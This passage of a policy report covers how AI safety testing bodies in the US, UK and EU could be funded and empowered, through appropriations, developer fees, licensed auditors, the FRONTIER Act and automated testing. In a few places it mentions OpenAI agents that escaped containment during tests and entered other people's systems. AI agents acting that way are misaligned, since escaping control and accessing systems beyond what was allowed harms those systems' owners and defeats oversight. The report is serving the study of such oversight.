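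IFP also suggests using a Commerce Department fund for one-off expenses, or selling evaluations to other agencies. Both could help for a year or two, but neither is a safe way to pay permanent staff.

Another bill, the EPIC Act, would create a NIST Foundation, a charity that could accept money from companies and philanthropists. IFP wants the foundation to pay for fellowships and partnerships while Congress keeps funding the core work, so that the centre would not depend on developers' money to test their models.

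### Where the proposals stand

Congress has been slow to act on any of this. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Some House Democrats asked the Speaker, Mike Johnson, to delay a recess until members had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Bills not enacted before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire and have to be reintroduced.

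A British parliamentary committee called for an AI bill in September 2026. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A British law could give UK AISI a right to test models and protect its freedom to publish. It would cost little but would not help much with a model that a company offered only to American customers.

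| Proposal | Main change | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Legal basis for the US centre and up to $20 million a year | Approved by committee in June 2026; no House vote by mid-September |
| Great American AI Act | $100 million a year for three years, new duties and a move out of NIST | Discussion draft, not introduced by July |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private auditors and emergency powers | Introduced on 23 July; in committee in September |
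| EPIC Act | A NIST Foundation to accept outside money | Introduced but not passed as of May |
| British AI bill | Could give UK AISI legal powers | Committee recommendation; the government wants international principles first |

### Does authority matter more than money?

Transformer argues that even a budget as large as Britain's might not give the US centre the authority it needs. UK AISI's experience in 2026 supports this, since its larger budget did not protect its early access to new models.

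Giving a body more authority can also cost less than hiring staff. If companies had been legally required to report incidents, governments would have learned about OpenAI's escaped agents without having to discover them. Giving a body the right to attend White House meetings costs almost nothing.

But authority has limited use without specialists, as the EU AI Office shows. Funding should therefore take priority where a body already has good access and influence but cannot test enough models. For UK AISI, a legal right to models now looks more urgent than another large budget increase. The US centre needs both more money and more authority, since it is too small for its tasks and officials can ignore it.

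### Making developers pay

Many regulators get their money from the companies they supervise. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had a budget of $944 million and about 2,800 staff in fiscal 2024, and it recovers roughly 85% of its budget through fees. It charges by the hour for work on a particular licence or inspection and uses annual fees to recover most of the rest.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises American national banks, receives no regular appropriation from Congress. It charges each bank a fee based on the bank's assets, with a surcharge for banks in poor condition. In 2023 it had about 3,500 staff and a budget of roughly $1.2 billion. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charges drug companies a fee for each application and a yearly fee for approved products. The fee for a new drug application with clinical data was $4.3 million in fiscal 2025.

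The nuclear formula could work for frontier AI. Suppose a testing body needs $84 million a year, with taxpayers paying 15% and developers paying the remaining $71.4 million. As in the earlier staffing example, six developers each release four models a year, and each full evaluation takes 92 staff-weeks. Each post costs $454,000 a year, or about $258 per hour of staff time.

| Part of the fee | Calculation | Per developer each year |
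|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 4 models × 3,680 hours × $258 | $3.8 million |
| Annual fee | Remaining $48.6 million ÷ 6 | $8.1 million |
| Total | | $11.9 million |

A company with annual revenue of $5 billion would pay about 0.24% of it. The 149 technical staff in IFP's full version of the centre could carry out these 24 evaluations by spending a third of their time on them.

A safety body funded by developers' fees would need legal authority to collect them, because under a voluntary scheme a company could avoid the evaluation charge by not submitting its model. Charging for each model might also tempt developers to describe a new model as an update, so a larger annual fee with smaller charges for each evaluation would probably work better.

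The EU charges very large online platforms for their supervision under the Digital Services Act, but the AI Act has no similar fee. The platform fee has a cap linked to profits. This would work poorly for AI because a developer can spend billions on new systems while making a loss. Revenue or spending on AI development would be a better basis.

### The risk of capture

A regulator that depends on a few companies for money may become reluctant to upset them. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a US regulator of savings banks, received 12% to 15% of its revenue from one bank, Washington Mutual, which failed in 2008. A Senate investigation found that the regulator had been too deferential to the bank, and Congress later abolished the regulator. In the AI example, each developer would provide about 14% of the testing body's budget.

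Companies may also expect something in return for their fees. The FDA agrees on review-time targets with the drug industry when Congress renews the fees. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA officials disputed the data, but the finding is a reason not to promise AI developers a quick result in exchange for payment.

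A legislature can reduce these risks by setting the formula itself, making payment compulsory and preventing companies from choosing a different regulator. It should also maintain enough public funding for the body to keep working if a large developer closes or sues it.

### Licensed private auditors

The FRONTIER Act would leave much of the checking to private companies. It would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties would fall on developers with revenue above $5 billion that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), each of these developers would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organisation" to assess how well the developer controlled catastrophic risks.

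The auditor could see unredacted company records at any time. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary could then restrict the model's development, release or use inside the company. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, with a right to a hearing and an appeal to the courts.

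This plan would fill two serious gaps in American oversight. Auditors would see how companies use models internally, which neither the US centre nor UK AISI has a right to do, and could pay their own staff industry salaries. The government would also have a clear procedure for restricting a dangerous model, instead of relying on letters and informal requests as it did for Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6. OpenAI has endorsed the audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

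The main weakness is that developers would choose and pay their own auditors. An auditor that reported too many problems could lose its largest client. The bill would have Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, report every year on whether auditors were independent of the AI industry. These reports could reveal a lack of independence, but probably only after auditors had approved several models.

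Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight begins too late without truly independent checks and records made at the time. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, OpenAI's staff let a test continue after an alert in June, and an auditor could judge that decision only if the company had recorded what they knew.

The plan also requires more government work than it first appears to. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to license auditors, write three sets of rules within 180 days and handle incident reports. The summary gives no budget or staffing figures for this office. Auditors would compete with the office for the same specialists.

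After the Hugging Face incident, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed for a committee vote on the FRONTIER Act in September and for new rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed the bill in committee that month.

Britain could do something similar on a smaller scale. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that UK AISI could help set requirements for companies that test AI systems for critical infrastructure, and that the national accreditation service could certify those that met them. This would help banks and power companies that buy AI systems. But certification would not give a British testing company access to an unreleased American model.

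### What went wrong at Boeing

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let aircraft manufacturers do much of the certification work on their own planes. About 1,500 Boeing employees had authority to act on the agency's behalf, and an FAA office of about 45 people supervised them.

Boeing's 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Boeing made the software more powerful during development but did not make sure that all the responsible FAA officials understood the change. The FAA also delegated part of the assessment of the software to Boeing. Faulty sensor readings activated MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

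The FAA had reasons to delegate. In 2019 its acting head told senators that doing all the certification work itself would require about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion. Most of that work is routine, and the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best. The FAA's mistake was to delegate certification of parts of a new and dangerous system before it understood how that system worked.

The same mistake is easier to make with frontier AI. A developer can keep training a model after an auditor has tested it, or give it new tools that make it more capable. AI auditors would also have much less to rely on than aircraft engineers, who have decades of accident data and established safety standards.

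A government that relies on private auditors therefore needs enough expertise to understand any change a developer makes after an audit and decide whether the model needs new tests. It should also use that expertise to run its own tests for dangers that involve secret information, such as weapons, and it must be able to repeat an audit without the auditor's test questions or software.

Repeating a quarter of the 24 evaluations in the earlier example would take 552 staff-weeks, or about 13 people working full time. The US centre could nearly do that now, but it would take half its technical staff. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that the Great American AI Act would require outside audits and also fund government experts to check the results. Combining the two is more sensible than treating auditors as a replacement for government staff.

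### Non-profits and other agencies

Non-profit evaluators such as METR have no shareholders who would profit from repeat business. They have also had better access to some internal systems than governments have. But they need donors, and a developer can refuse them access. They suit difficult investigations better than routine testing of every model, which would require steady funding and many more staff.

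Other government agencies can supply expertise that a testing body will never have enough of. For example, the Energy Department can help with nuclear risks and the National Security Agency with hacking. This can be cheaper than the testing body hiring its own specialists, though it may have to wait when the other agency is busy.

The Federation of American Scientists wants the Defense Department to use federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to check the NSA's assessments of frontier models. These centres already have technical staff and secure buildings, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. However, the centres might hesitate to criticise the department that pays them.

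### Using AI to do the testing

AI systems can already do some of the testing. For example, Petri, a tool Anthropic released in 2025, uses one model to question another and a third to score the conversations.

If running tests and reading transcripts takes 60% of the 92 staff-weeks in a full evaluation, and AI could do nine-tenths of this work, each evaluation would take about 42 staff-weeks. The US centre could then publish eight reports a year with the staff it now needs for four, the same increase that NIST expects from 34 extra posts. The extra computing would probably cost much less than 34 salaries.

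The 60% is an assumption, and automated graders make mistakes, as the international network's ten-language test showed. A grader may also miss a fault it shares with the model it is testing. It would be especially risky to rely on a developer's own model to judge whether that developer's next model is safe.

If staff check only a random sample of the grades, they might miss an error in grading the only transcript in which a model gave working instructions for a weapon. They should therefore also read all the most worrying transcripts.

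Automated testing also needs supervision, as UK AISI's incident in July 2026 showed. Automation can replace many hours of routine work, but it makes specialists who can design tests and recognise strange results more valuable.

### Doing less

A body can also close a gap by dropping tasks. Cavanaugh and Camilleri advise against overstretching UK AISI's technical staff. The best argument for this advice is that the institute can't quickly replace an experienced red-teamer, even with more money. Red-teamers who work on a grant programme or help businesses adopt AI have less time to look for weaknesses in new models.

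Cavanaugh and Camilleri also suggest that the institute rely less on testing before release, since it can no longer count on early access to models, and do more research on verification and on ways to identify and trace AI agents. This would make it less dependent on developers, but cutting testing too much would be a mistake. Few other organisations can test unreleased models from several companies, and the chance to do this work helps the institute recruit. Research grants and support for the British testing industry are easier to hand over.

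The US centre could save money by leaving trade diplomacy to other officials. IFP estimates that the workstream that includes representing American interests abroad costs $10.2 million a year, slightly more than the centre's whole appropriation. Some of that workstream is necessary, since the centre has to tell other agencies what it finds.

Voss argued in 2024 that most staff at the EU AI Office would have to work on the most advanced models, because these demand expertise in every kind of systemic risk and change quickly. The Office's safety unit has about 40 people. Dividing their time equally among 30 providers would give each provider little more than one person, while concentrating on six would give each almost seven.

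If the Office put the top six models first, it could miss other dangerous ones, because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed models at hacking. Smaller providers also have legal duties, and their competitors could reasonably complain if the Office never enforced those duties. To address both problems, the Office could briefly check smaller providers' documents and start a full review when a cheap test or an incident raised concern.

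### The case against a larger state role

The Trump administration generally prefers cooperation to regulation. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised this approach in September. Developers know their systems better than officials do, and a rule that takes two years to write may be obsolete by the time it takes effect. OpenAI or Google may also be able to afford fees and audits more easily than a new competitor could.

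Opponents of a larger state role can also point to the American government's behaviour in 2026, such as its poorly explained decisions on Mythos and Fable. A licensing system could let the same officials punish a company they disliked. That risk is a good argument for requiring written reasons, time limits and court review, as the FRONTIER Act does for its emergency powers.

It is a weaker argument for leaving safety to the companies. In September, President Trump asked them for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, but ABC News carried a report in November that his administration had not said how it would monitor the results. OpenAI had strong reasons to contain its own agents that summer and still failed to do so. The people whose systems the agents entered had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests.

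Some politicians want a much larger government role. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed banning superintelligence, and progressives envision a new Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A department could bring scattered powers together and be represented in the cabinet, but it would take years to build and would need many of the specialists that existing bodies already struggle to hire.

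### Matching the option to the gap

| Gap | Best option | Cost | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few staff for the full list of tasks | A larger regular budget, or compulsory fees | $75–120 million a year for the US centre | The body can't recruit fast enough, or becomes too close to the companies that pay it |
| Pay too low for a few senior specialists | Special salaries | About $1.4 million a year for 15 people | The pay is still far below industry's |
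| No right to test a model | Legislation | Little money, but political effort | The developer doesn't offer the model in that country |
| Officials ignore or suppress findings | A legal role in decisions and a duty to publish summaries | Very little | Leaders replace the director or misuse exceptions for secrecy |
| No view of a developer's internal systems | Licensed auditors, with government staff repeating some of their work | Mostly paid by developers | Auditors protect their clients |
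| Missing expertise in weapons or hacking | Help from other agencies and public research centres | Staff time or contracts | The other agency has more urgent work |
| Too much routine testing | Automation, with people checking the results | Computing and specialist supervision | The testing model misses the same faults as the model it tests |
| More tasks than any likely budget can cover | A narrower mandate | Some risks get less attention | A neglected model or danger turns out to matter |
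| Nobody knows how to test for a danger | Research funding, and caution about claims that a model is safe | Uncertain | The research doesn't succeed in time |
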